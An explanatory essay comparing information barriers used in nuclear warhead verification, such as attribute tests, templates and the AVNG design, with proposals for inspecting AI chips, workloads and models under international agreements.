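# Information barriers from nuclear warhead verification as a model for AI chip inspection

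## The inspection problem that warheads and AI hardware share

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets an inspector learn whether a secret object passes an agreed test without seeing the underlying measurements. American laboratories began designing such barriers for nuclear warheads in the late 1980s. Teams in Russia, Britain, Norway and China later built their own, some in joint projects such as the Trilateral Initiative of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the UK–Norway Initiative. More recently, researchers working on international AI agreements have turned to nuclear verification for help. Governments that sign such an agreement will want to know what their rivals' AI chips are doing, but the rivals will not want to hand over their models to show it.

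### Evidence that gives away the secret

Suppose two states agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads, and one of them presents a closed container for inspection. The other has to decide whether it holds a real warhead or a dummy. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) describes two risks. A cheating state could dismantle "hoax objects" and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve, while an honest but careless one could reveal enough of its design for an adversary to tune countermeasures against it. The risks are linked because a measurement that reliably tells a warhead from a dummy has to capture what makes it a warhead, such as how much plutonium it contains and how the parts fit together, which the owner keeps classified.

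Arms control treaties have so far avoided the problem by having the United States and Russia count missile silos, submarines and bombers and attribute an agreed number of warheads to each, according to a 2014 review by Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Under New START, the treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, inspectors could use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object contained no nuclear material, according to Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how, under the same treaty, the host opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the objects inside, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their technical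 features.

That cover is the crudest kind of information barrier. It lets inspectors count objects but hides their shape, so they cannot tell a warhead from another object of the same size. This limitation matters because, as *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out, limits on delivery systems leave large stockpiles of surplus warheads. A treaty that limited every warhead, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check the warheads themselves. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, worry about leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

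In the AI version of the dilemma, suppose two states agree to run only models that both have approved. The owner of a data centre could show inspectors a full record of what its chips computed, but the inspectors would have to check that record. The obvious way is to re-run part of the computation and compare the results. Cankaya's 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists what an exact re-run requires: the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was split among chips, the number of requests processed together, and the model's exact weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The record would also contain whatever the customers typed.

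An inspector could ask for coarser figures that reveal less, such as the total amount of arithmetic in a training run or the share of chip time spent on training. Cankaya expects such figures to be too coarse for the rules he proposes, which include lists of approved models and forbidden uses. A total might be enough to enforce a cap on the size of training runs, but the inspector would need grounds to believe it, and finding them would again require the detailed record.

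### Host, inspector and the device between them

In both fields, the host owns the secret object or the data centre, and the inspector wants evidence of compliance. AI papers mostly call the host the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the two are rival states, each colluding with its own companies and each with the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. The prover wants to run forbidden work undetected, and the verifier wants to steal weights, code and training data.

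The host will not let the inspector look, and the inspector will not take the host's word, so a device has to take the measurements. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the barrier around such a device as an electronic or software layer that shields the raw data and shows only a pass or a fail for each property. Both sides then distrust the device, the host because it may store or transmit what it measures, and the inspector because the host may have rigged it to pass anything.

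Arms control specialists call the processes that address these two worries certification and authentication. Certification is how the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use around a weapon and that it neither stores nor transmits sensitive information. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the device works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Vavrek and colleagues, who give both definitions, add that this sense of authentication is unrelated to checking a computer user's identity. The same literature also speaks of authenticating a warhead, which means establishing that the warhead is genuine.

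The two processes conflict. To certify a device, the host's engineers want to take it apart, preferably alone, but time alone with it is also their best chance to alter it. New START used a compromise for its neutron counters. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could then spend eight hours examining and partly disassembling it with the inspectors present, and the equipment stayed in a host-controlled facility between uses.

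That is tolerable for a simple counter used mainly to confirm that there is nothing to detect. A device that authenticates warheads is a more tempting target, and Vavrek and colleagues sketch one way to attack it. The host hides code that duplicates a random tenth of the gamma-ray detections during the known hours of the inspection, then submits a weapon with a tenth of its gamma-emitting material removed. Over many weapons, the removed material adds up to a secret stockpile. An inspector could guard against this by taking the raw data home to analyse, but the host cannot permit that.

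### What a warhead emits and what a chip leaves behind

Plutonium comes in several isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Plutonium-239 is the main ingredient of a plutonium weapon. Plutonium-240 builds up the longer nuclear fuel stays in a reactor, and weapon designers want little of it. Each isotope emits gamma rays, a very energetic form of light, at characteristic energies. A detector that sorts gamma rays by energy produces a spectrum, which a physicist can use to work out which isotopes are present and in what proportion. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, often several at once, and counting them helps estimate the plutonium's mass.

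Uranium is harder to detect than plutonium because uranium-235 emits low-energy gamma rays, which other materials in the weapon absorb. Yan and Glaser describe systems that use an outside radiation source to provoke a stronger signal. Absorption also contributes to the secrecy problem. Each layer of material around the core weakens some energies more than others, so a good spectrum carries information about the layers as well as the plutonium.

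An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Training processes large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, while inference uses the weights unchanged to answer requests. A job of either kind is called a workload. The same chip can run both, and it looks the same whichever it has run.

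A centrifuge that enriches uranium scatters particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. That is a fair description of what remains after a computation finishes, but a running chip draws power and exchanges data with its neighbours. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, lists tamper-detecting power meters as a possible tool, but adds that they cannot attest to internal information about the computation.

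Much of the evidence therefore has to come from records, which a host can forge. The usual defence is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the file changes the string, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The host hands over the string on the day of the computation and keeps the file. If the inspector asks about that day a year later, the host has to produce the original file, because an altered version would not match the string. Until then, the inspector has no practical way to reconstruct the file from the string, provided the file is large and unpredictable. However, a host can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, and someone or something still has to read the file to decide whether the work broke a rule.

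### Three things that inspecting AI chips can mean

Writers on AI verification use "inspection" for at least three different tasks, and the comparison with warheads fits them unequally well.

A chip check tests whether the chips are the ones the host declared, in the declared number and place, and whether anyone has modified them. This is close to ordinary arms control, where nuclear inspectors already rely on serial numbers, tamper-evident seals, cameras and random sampling. Baker argues that inspectors could adapt these accounting methods to AI chips. The secrets at stake are comparatively modest, mostly where the data centres are and how much computing power they hold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even this basic information could reveal other strategically sensitive facts. Baker replies that states have accepted similar disclosures before, since nearly all of them disclosed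 the locations of their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A workload check establishes whether the chips ran training or inference, with which model, and on what data. It involves the most sensitive secrets, and nuclear experience offers the least guidance here because no nuclear treaty required inspectors to judge how someone used a computer. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and four co-authors suggest chips that sign certificates about their own work. A certificate could attest that a model came from specific code and data, or that a text came from a specific model and input. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson instead compares a chip's activity with an earlier recording of permitted work. He likens that recording to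 the template in warhead verification, a stored measurement of a reference item that inspectors compare with later items.

A model check examines the finished model. One of Baker's sample rules from 2023 would stop a model's training once its offensive cyber capabilities reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. Of the three tasks, this one looks most like measuring a warhead, because it involves a secret object, an agreed threshold and a yes-or-no result. The UN board describes a version that relies on confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips. One side supplies the model and the other supplies the test questions. Both review the test program, and neither learns anything about the other's contribution beyond the result. The board does not expect this protection to hold against every state. It also considers current methods for understanding a model's inner workings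 inadequate for verifying them to another party, so a model check would have to rely on the model's behavior in tests.

None of these checks provides much assurance alone. A host could submit a harmless model for testing and run a different one in the data centre, which is equivalent to presenting a hoax warhead for inspection. It could also comply fully on its declared chips and do the forbidden work on undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that workload certificates do not cover undeclared clusters.

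### Who proposed the transfer

Baker, then at Stanford University and working mainly as a contractor for the AI company OpenAI, made the general case for learning from nuclear verification. He reviewed three families of agreements: nonproliferation treaties, under which IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material; limits on deployed American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons; and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure. Weaker earlier systems did fail, as when Iraq came close to building a bomb under IAEA inspection, with a secret programme in buildings next to the ones it had declared.

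Baker then considered whether AI verification would face worse obstacles than those negotiators had raised in the nuclear case, chiefly secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent. He concluded that it need not, if someone develops secure and affordable methods of checking hardware that protect privacy, and if states set up an early, incomplete inspection system that they can extend once there is political will.

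Much depends on the first of those preparations. The good record that Baker reports comes from treaties under which inspectors counted missiles, weighed canisters and monitored sensors for explosions. Those treaties did not depend on a barrier around a secret object, so their record is weak evidence that such a barrier would hold. Baker himself says it is unclear whether inspectors could verify AI rules with as little access to valuable research as nuclear inspectors have needed.

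Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He proposes that isolated computers inside the host's data centre examine samples of the secret records and release only a verdict, and he cites two American information barriers for warheads, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents. He also warns that arms control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips.

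Yan and Glaser report that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, so "failed" is a harsh word for it. But nuclear specialists agree with Cankaya that authentication, which means convincing a suspicious party that the electronics hide nothing, remains unsolved. Vavrek and colleagues call it an open problem. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet inspect modern digital circuits completely, because their features are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. In AI inspection this problem arises twice, because the hardware under inspection consists of the same kind of circuitry as the device that inspects it.

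No treaty yet uses either kind of barrier. The neutron-beam paper, from May 2026, still treats work with real nuclear weapons as something to prepare for, and Kimpson, writing in November 2026, describes agreements on AI compute as still to come. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on checks built into AI chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic expect mass production within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it cannot be done.

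## Which properties of plutonium were measured, and against what thresholds

A detailed gamma-ray spectrum of a weapon component is secret, but a single agreed fact about the component need not be. Suppose both sides agree that an item should contain more than 500 grams of plutonium. A computer behind the information barrier calculates the mass, compares it with 500 grams and switches on a green or a red light. The inspector learns only whether the mass is above the limit. In *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, MacArthur describes the general method, in which the system compares a classified result with an unclassified threshold and releases only the outcome.

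The threshold is hard to choose because it is public. A threshold close to the true value nearly discloses it, but one far below lets many other objects pass. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, warn that the test loses its relevance if the threshold is so far from the real values that it no longer singles out warheads.

### Three attributes, then six

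The experts of the Trilateral Initiative settled on three attributes, which Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) list in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*: the presence of plutonium, a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, and a plutonium mass above an agreed threshold. They left the mass threshold open and expected it to depend on the inventory.

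A low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is a sign of weapons-grade plutonium. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) describes a piece of American weapons-grade plutonium that was 93.5% plutonium-239 and 6.0% plutonium-240, a ratio of about 0.064.

All three attributes concern plutonium. Uranium is hard to detect by its gamma rays and even harder to detect by its neutrons. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, a gram of plutonium-240 emits about 1,000 neutrons a second, while a gram of uranium-238 emits fewer than one a minute and a gram of uranium-235 emits fewer still.

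In August 2000 American laboratories demonstrated a larger system to Russian officials at Los Alamos. It kept the Trilateral attributes and added three more.

| Attribute | Detector | What the system calculates | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma | Strength of characteristic plutonium peaks | Peaks pass a statistical test at five standard errors |
| Isotopic ratio | Gamma | Plutonium-240 divided by plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
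| Mass | Neutron and gamma | Plutonium-240 mass divided by its share of the plutonium | Above 500 g |
| Age | Gamma | Time since chemical separation | Separated before 1 January 1997 |
| Absence of oxide | Neutron and gamma | The neutron ratio alpha, and a gamma peak at 871 keV | Not both alpha above 0.5 and a peak at three standard errors |
| Symmetry | Neutron | Count in each of eight detector banks against their average | No bank more than 15% from the average |

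White's *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (2012) reports that the system measured all six properties at the same time in about an hour.

The 500-gram threshold came from a fact the United States had already declassified, that every American pit (the core of a weapon) that uses plutonium has at least 500 grams of it. Publishing the threshold therefore revealed nothing classified. But the threshold is low, at one-eighth of the 4 kilograms that, according to another declassified US statement, is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive.

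Other designs used different thresholds. Yan and Glaser report a mass threshold of 2 kilograms for the Russian-built system that grew out of the Trilateral work. For Russia's storage facility at Mayak, MacArthur and colleagues set the threshold as a percentage of the mass the host declared for each container, with the percentage still to be agreed. A percentage makes the test equally strict for light and heavy items, but it only works if the host is willing to declare a mass. Yan and Glaser found no consensus on exact values even for the basic attributes.

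### Isotopes from gamma rays

The gamma detector in these systems is a crystal of very pure germanium, cooled to about 100 degrees above absolute zero. A gamma ray that deposits all its energy in the crystal adds one count at that energy, and the counts build up into peaks. Physicists measure the energies in thousands of electron-volts, or keV.

The analysis described by MacArthur and colleagues detects plutonium using only the energy window between 630 and 670 keV. Plutonium-239 has peaks there at 646.0 and 658.9 keV, and if both appear, the container holds plutonium. To find the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the software compares the area of the plutonium-240 peak at 642.5 keV with that of the plutonium-239 peak at 646.0 keV, and corrects for how often each isotope emits at its energy. Because the two energies are so close, the container weakens both peaks almost equally, so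 the software can calculate the ratio even though the inspector does not know what lies between the plutonium and the detector.

The designers chose this energy window because its gamma rays pass through thick storage containers and because the only plutonium isotopes detectable there are the two the test needs. They preferred not to analyse the rest of the spectrum for this purpose because it would reveal more about the item.

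Even at 600 keV, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium absorbs half of the gamma rays, so the detector mostly measures the outer layer. Göttsche and Kirchner consider the isotopic measurement robust behind limited shielding, provided the plutonium's composition is the same throughout.

The age test works because plutonium-241, a minor ingredient, gradually decays into americium-241. Chemical processing removes the americium, so the proportion of americium indicates when the material was last purified. The cut-off is January 1997, so newly produced plutonium fails the test.

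### Why mass takes two detectors

The gamma detector could in principle estimate mass as well, but plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays, which hides most of the material from the detector. Göttsche and Kirchner cite a test in which a gamma-only system measured a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239 and returned a minimum estimate of 290 grams, which would have failed the 500-gram threshold.

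Kouzes and Geelhood (2000), in *Methods for Attribute Measurement and Alternatives to Multiplicity Counting*, were more optimistic about gamma rays. They argued that one large germanium detector, at about $50,000, could measure all six attributes, and that the most capable neutron counter would add roughly $1 million. They estimated that gamma measurements would underestimate mass by up to a factor of two. For the solid ball, the underestimate was nearly a factor of eight, which is a good reason to pay for neutron measurement. They thought that calibration on known samples could improve the gamma estimate, but an inspector lacks known samples that resemble a weapon component.

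Neutrons escape from plutonium more easily than gamma rays do. A neutron multiplicity counter surrounds the item with tubes of helium-3 gas embedded in polyethylene, which slows the neutrons so that the gas can absorb them. The counter records how many neutrons arrive and how often two or three arrive close together in time.

A simple count cannot give the mass, because neutrons come from three sources. Some come from plutonium-240 splitting spontaneously. Others come from further fissions that those neutrons set off. The rest appear when alpha particles, another product of plutonium's decay, strike light elements such as oxygen. MacArthur and colleagues write the rate of single neutrons as

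S = F × ε × M × ν × (1 + α)

Here F is the rate of spontaneous fissions, ε is the fraction of neutrons that the counter detects, M is the multiplication from further fissions, and ν is the average number of neutrons per spontaneous fission, about 2.2. α (alpha) is the number of neutrons from light elements for each neutron from spontaneous fission. The designers know ε and ν beforehand, which leaves three unknowns in one equation. The rates of pairs and triplets depend on the same unknowns in different ways and give two more equations, so the computer can solve for F, M and α.

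Ignoring multiplication would badly distort the mass estimate for large items. Kouzes and Geelhood estimate that in 4 kilograms of plutonium, multiplication can double the number of neutrons and raise the number of neutron pairs tenfold. Near 500 grams, it inflates the measured mass by at most 28%, so a cheaper counter might be adequate if the threshold is that low.

F gives the mass of plutonium-240, but the attribute concerns the total mass of plutonium. Calculating the total requires the share that is plutonium-240, which the gamma detector supplies. For example, 100 grams of plutonium-240 could come from 2 kilograms of plutonium if the share is 5%, or from 500 grams if it is 20%. The test method for these counters published by ASTM (2017), a standards organisation, also starts with the neutron analysis and then converts the result to total mass.

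The neutron analysis also helps with the oxide test. Weapon cores are metal, while plutonium in storage or in fuel is often an oxide. Oxygen raises alpha, and the demonstration system also looked for a gamma peak at 871 keV. It reported oxide only when both signs appeared, so an item without the peak passed. In May 2000, three months before the demonstration, Kouzes and Geelhood called this attribute an open issue because recent measurements had linked the 871-keV peak to nitrogen instead of oxygen. If those measurements were right, a missing peak is poor evidence that oxygen is absent.

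Symmetry is the simplest of the six properties to calculate. Eight banks of neutron detectors stand around the item, and the computer compares each bank's count with the average of all eight. If the average is 1,000 counts and one bank records 1,160, the item fails.

### One container, six answers

Take an invented container that holds 2,100 grams of plutonium metal, 95% plutonium-239 and 5% plutonium-240, which a factory last purified in 1985.

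The plutonium peaks appear, so the item passes the presence test. The ratio is 5 divided by 95, or 0.053, well under 0.1. A measurement error of 5%, the accuracy that Kouzes and Geelhood quote from a draft requirement, would raise it only to about 0.055. The plutonium was purified well before 1997. Alpha is 0.1, too low for oxide regardless of the measurement at 871 keV. Counts in the eight neutron banks range from 7% below their average to 8% above it, so the item also passes the symmetry test.

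The container holds 105 grams of plutonium-240, which emits about 107,000 neutrons a second before any multiplication. A perfect counter would measure all 105 grams. The computer then divides by the plutonium-240 fraction, 0.05, to get a total plutonium mass of 2,100 grams. This is so far above a 500-gram threshold that no plausible error would change the result.

A small measurement error can determine whether a container passes the 2,000-gram threshold. If a container held 2,100 grams of plutonium and the gamma detector put the share of plutonium-240 at 5.25% instead of 5%, the calculated mass would drop to exactly 2,000 grams, even if the neutron count were correct. Suppose all the errors together give the mass a standard error of 100 grams, so that about two thirds of repeated measurements fall within 100 grams of the truth. An honest host who presents a hundred such containers should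 then expect about 16 red lights.

The host would ask for a lower threshold. But suppose the inspector also wants to reject a similar item with only 1,900 grams. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the two sides face these odds:

| Mass threshold | Chance that the 2,100 g item fails | Chance that the 1,900 g item passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 g | 0.1% | 84% |
| 1,900 g | 2% | 50% |
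| 2,000 g | 16% | 16% |
| 2,100 g | 50% | 2% |
| 2,200 g | 84% | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold reduces false fails but increases false passes. The specification by MacArthur and colleagues favours the honest host because it requires the expected items to pass by a margin of three standard errors. For this container, that means a threshold of 1,800 grams, which the lighter item would usually pass too.

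A more accurate measurement helps both sides. Counting four times as long halves the random error, and with a standard error of 50 grams, a 2,000-gram threshold would give the wrong result for each item only about 2% of the time. However, the same specification limits a normal measurement to one hour. Longer counts also don't reduce errors that push every measurement in the same direction, which shielding can cause. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated 2 kilograms of plutonium inside a standard storage container and found that the container raised the neutron count rate by 33%, partly because its lining slowed the neutrons and made them easier to detect.

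The counters are accurate under good conditions. Savannah River National Laboratory (2025) measured the plutonium-240 in pure plutonium samples to within 2%, but the error rose to about 8% for a mixed-oxide sample. The laboratory's staff could compare those results with known samples, which an inspector facing a sealed container cannot do.

### Calibrating on the wrong plutonium

Inspectors normally check an instrument by measuring something whose contents they have verified independently. The ideal reference is an item from the inventory under inspection, because it has the same shape, packing and composition as the rest. This is impossible with weapon components, because verifying the reference item would reveal the secrets the barrier is meant to protect. Langner and colleagues conclude that the host can offer only unclassified reference materials, which cannot truly represent the inventory.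 The method therefore has to work after calibration on plutonium that may be quite unlike the inspected items.

This requirement influenced the choice of detectors. In the neutron equations, the counter's properties are the same for every item, and the number of neutrons per fission is a known constant. Operators can measure the counter's efficiency with californium-252, another isotope that fissions spontaneously. Its neutrons are slightly faster than plutonium's, but in a simulation by Göttsche and Kirchner this changed the efficiency by only 3.3%. An alternative technique that times neutrons with faster detectors needs calibration samples that match the item in shape, density and composition, which is a serious disadvantage here.

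The equations themselves assume that the item is a single point, with every neutron equally likely to cause another fission and equally likely to reach a detector. A real component has a size and shape that the inspector does not know. A correct result on an unclassified sample is good evidence that the device works on that sample, but to trust it on a weapon component, the inspector has to assume that the equations still work for an undisclosed shape. Göttsche and Kirchner say that none of the quantitative attribute tests is robust without sufficient information about shielding. They suggest that hosts disclose the design of the storage container, which is easier for a separate component than for an assembled warhead.

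### Weapons plutonium that is not a weapon

An item that passes all three Trilateral tests contains a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium. It need not be a warhead or ever have been part of one, because the same metal in another form could have the same isotopes and mass. This was tolerable for the Trilateral Initiative, which dealt with weapons material headed for storage, but it is a serious gap in a treaty that gives a state credit for each warhead it dismantles.

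The three extra American attributes narrow the gap by excluding new plutonium, some oxide and lopsided objects. Different objects can still pass, and the host chooses which one to present. More attributes would narrow the gap further, but each one would disclose another fact about the weapon and add another chance that a genuine item fails.

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) thought radiation measurements alone were unlikely to be robust enough to authenticate warheads under a global treaty covering many designs. It noted that accuracy falls for more complex designs, such as two-stage thermonuclear weapons, and proposed combining the measurements with other technical and administrative evidence. *Nuclear Warhead Authentication Based on Gamma and Neutron Emissions*, a research project at the Hamburg peace institute IFSH, also says it is not yet known how closely other materials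 could imitate a warhead's radiation.

### Comparing with a known warhead

The main alternative is to measure one warhead that both parties accept as genuine and use the result as a template. The system then checks whether a new measurement matches the template within an agreed tolerance, so the parties do not have to agree on a mass or a ratio, and the system does not have to calculate either.

Matching a template is stronger evidence than passing a set of attribute tests. Two objects can both contain more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium and still produce different spectra, because the surrounding materials and the arrangement of the parts affect what reaches the detector. In a blind experiment that Yan and Glaser describe, an American neutron and gamma system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, although it had no information barrier. An attribute system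 cannot identify an item's type. Templates also avoid much of the calibration problem, since the reference item has the same structure as the items later compared with it.

Warhead signatures are still not conclusive. Fichtlscherer and Kütt (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nuclear Warhead Signatures*, point out that authentication is safe only if the signature is unique, and that its uniqueness depends on both the object and how inspectors measure it.

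Yan and Glaser report broad agreement that templates suit a treaty covering many items of the same type, while attributes suit a treaty covering different items that share a few features. They also report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. But most research moved to attributes in the 1990s, partly because Mayak required a test for weapons plutonium and partly because nobody had resolved how to handle the secret information in a template.

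An attribute system can erase its measurements as soon as it shows its result, but a template has to be kept until the next inspection, perhaps for years. The template contains much of what the host wants to hide, so the inspector cannot take it home. If the host alone keeps it, the inspector cannot be sure it is still the same template. The two sides therefore need joint custody that neither can break without the other noticing.

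The template is also reliable only if the first item measured is a real warhead. If it is a dummy, matching dummies will pass and real warheads will fail. Specialists call a trustworthy reference the "golden warhead". Yan and Glaser suggest letting inspectors choose one at random from the weapons deployed on missiles. This is persuasive because a state that armed its own missiles with dummies would weaken its deterrent, but it requires the host to open its deployed forces to inspectors before the first measurement.

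Newer protocols try to avoid storing secret data. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* describes template methods from Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that aim to protect the design during the measurement. In the Princeton version, the host loads the detectors in advance with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. A genuine warhead fills in what is missing and leaves a blank result, so the inspector never records an image of the weapon. The host must still prepare the negative from a reference warhead, so the inspector needs a reason to believe that the reference is real.

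## How the information barrier holds the data in

Attribute tests and template comparisons both need detailed measurements of a secret object, and those measurements have to exist somewhere, at least briefly. In *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, Sastre (1988), of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, imagined an impartial inspector who examines the object freely, tells his colleagues only whether it complies, and then reliably forgets the visit. Sastre called this scenario "totally unrealistic" and proposed replacing the inspector with a machine that displays one agreed result and retains nothing.

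American, Russian and IAEA experts later specified such a machine for the Trilateral Initiative. They called it the AVNG, short for an attribute verification system with neutron counting and gamma-ray spectrometry. Langner and colleagues described the design in 2001, before anyone had built the machine.

### One measurement in the AVNG

The AVNG has two shielded parts joined by a shielded bundle of cables. The detector enclosure contains a neutron multiplicity counter and a germanium gamma-ray detector, with room for the plutonium container. The electronics cabinet contains the computers. The shielding blocks electromagnetic signals, so nobody outside can pick up the measurements by radio or send instructions in. A filter on the power supply blocks signals that might travel in or out along the mains cable.

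Before measuring anything secret, the operator has to complete a fixed start-up sequence: a gamma-ray calibration, a background measurement, and a measurement of californium-252 to confirm that the neutron counter works. Then the container goes into the enclosure and the door closes.

The operator starts the measurement with a push button. In another version, a sensor detects the type of container and selects the right measurement. The operator has no keyboard and cannot change the settings.

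The detectors convert neutrons and gamma rays into electrical pulses, which travel through the cables to the cabinet. One unit records how many neutrons arrive close together, and another sorts the gamma rays by energy. Two simple computers analyse the two sets of data, and a further unit compares the results with the agreed thresholds. The mass calculation needs both neutron and gamma-ray results, so some secret data must stay in memory until both are available. Under the specification, both detectors should preferably measure at the same time to shorten this period.

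The computers have no hard drives or other mechanical drives. Their software is stored in read-only memory chips, and all the secret data stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The software resembles the IAEA's standard analysis programs, but the specification excludes every function the test doesn't need.

Finally, the system displays a yes or a no. The specification would also allow an archive of these answers, since they are not secret, but in 2001 the experts had not yet worked out how to store them.

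Every line into or out of the system passes through a data barrier, a component that lets only the permitted signal through, and only in one direction. The wire from a push button can carry a command in but no measurements out, and the wire to the display can only carry an answer out.

Secrets could leak from places other than the display. Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, set requirements for the six-attribute system that American laboratories demonstrated in 2000, and they identify three routes by which secrets could escape. First, secret data could come out alongside the permitted answer. Second, they could leave through another connection or operation, such as the power supply or a maintenance visit. Third, they could radiate from the equipment as sound, light or radio waves.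 A data barrier deals with the first route and shielding with the third. For the second, their simplest advice is to have as few connections as possible.

### Open mode, secure mode and the watchdog

The AVNG has two modes. In open mode, which is for unclassified material, inspectors can attach monitors or printers to look at the raw data. In secure mode, which is for secret items, the system gives only yes-or-no answers, and nobody can physically attach another output device. Secure mode is the default, and the operator does not control the switches that change the mode. The type of container could set them instead.

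A separate device, the security watchdog, and an emergency switch control the power. If anyone breaks into the system while it is in secure mode, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the volatile memory. This method is reliable because no program has to find and delete the data. The watchdog keeps the power off until someone has taken the system out of secure mode and a set time has passed, presumably to make sure the memory is empty.

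The watchdog and the mode switches have no direct connection to the measuring equipment except through the power supply, so the detectors and analysis computers receive no signal that reveals which mode the system is in. This helps protect the inspector against a dishonest host who hides code that makes the system measure correctly in open mode, when the inspector can see the raw data, but show a green light for everything in secure mode. The hidden code would need to detect the change of mode, and the design includes no wire that carries this information. An inspector who has watched the system measure a known sample correctly in open mode therefore has some reason to expect the same behavior in secure mode. MacArthur also thinks that having two modes helps the inspector gain confidence, particularly if the parties can show that the data-collecting computers are independent of the mode.

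The separation removes the most convenient trigger for such code but leaves others. In *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001), Russian experts reviewing an American system considered code that responds to a radioactive label hidden in or on the inspected item. A clock could also trigger the code, since the tampering that Vavrek and colleagues sketched works only during the known hours of an inspection. The secret item itself could be a trigger, because its detector readings may be quite different from those of the unclassified samples that inspectors see in open mode.

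Secure mode also made faults hard to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. Engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode gave them no diagnostic information. Ordinary safeguards equipment has an interactive display that helps an IAEA inspector work out what is wrong, but the AVNG specification allows only "OK" or "not OK" in secure mode. Langner and colleagues suggest a private display on which the host could read error codes, with a data barrier to assure the inspector that the host was not using it to tamper. This would help with repairs, but it would add another line through the barrier and give one side information that the other lacks.

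### The design rules and whom they serve

Four rules explain most of these choices. They do not serve the two sides equally.

| Rule | How the AVNG follows it | Benefit to the host | Benefit to the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include only the functions the test needs | Reduced software, no hard drives | Fewer ways to mishandle secret data | Less hardware and code to examine |
| Use few lines | Only essential connections, each with a one-way data barrier | Fewer routes for a leak | Fewer routes for outside interference with the measurement |
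| Send few bits | Button presses in, yes or no out | Little room for secrets in the output | Little, and fewer clues when something goes wrong |
| Separate security from measurement | The watchdog controls only the power | Protection that does not depend on the analysis software | A reason to expect the same behavior in both modes |

The two sides agree most easily on the rule that the system should be simple. Landry, Gratton and MacArthur (2002) compared systems with several simple processors to systems with one powerful processor. They preferred several, because a simple processor that runs one task at a time is easier to inspect than a complex one that runs many at once. MacArthur also recommends building the system from modules with one function each, so that engineers can test or replace one module without affecting the others.

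Other precautions mainly protect the host. MacArthur says the best way to protect data is never to acquire them. Where the system needs secret data, he wants several simple layers of protection, so that no single failure can release anything. Sastre adds that every measurement should last a fixed time, because if the machine stopped as soon as it had enough data, a short measurement would suggest that the source was strong.

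Whiteson and MacArthur also rank the ways to deal with a possible leak. The best is to eliminate the problem, as the AVNG does by leaving out the hard drives. The second is to find another method that gives the same result, and the third is to block the leak with hardware or software. Rules for people come last because people make mistakes, especially over many years.

The rules for storing secret data became stricter over time. In *Information Barrier Functional Requirements*, drafted for a Trilateral workshop, MacArthur and Whiteson (1998) assumed that the system might archive some secret measurements in a form that the host could not alter and the inspector could not read. Their 1999 requirements for the American demonstration ruled out any archive of secret data. A ban is easier for the host to accept, but it means nobody can go back to the original measurement if the two sides later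 disagree about a result.

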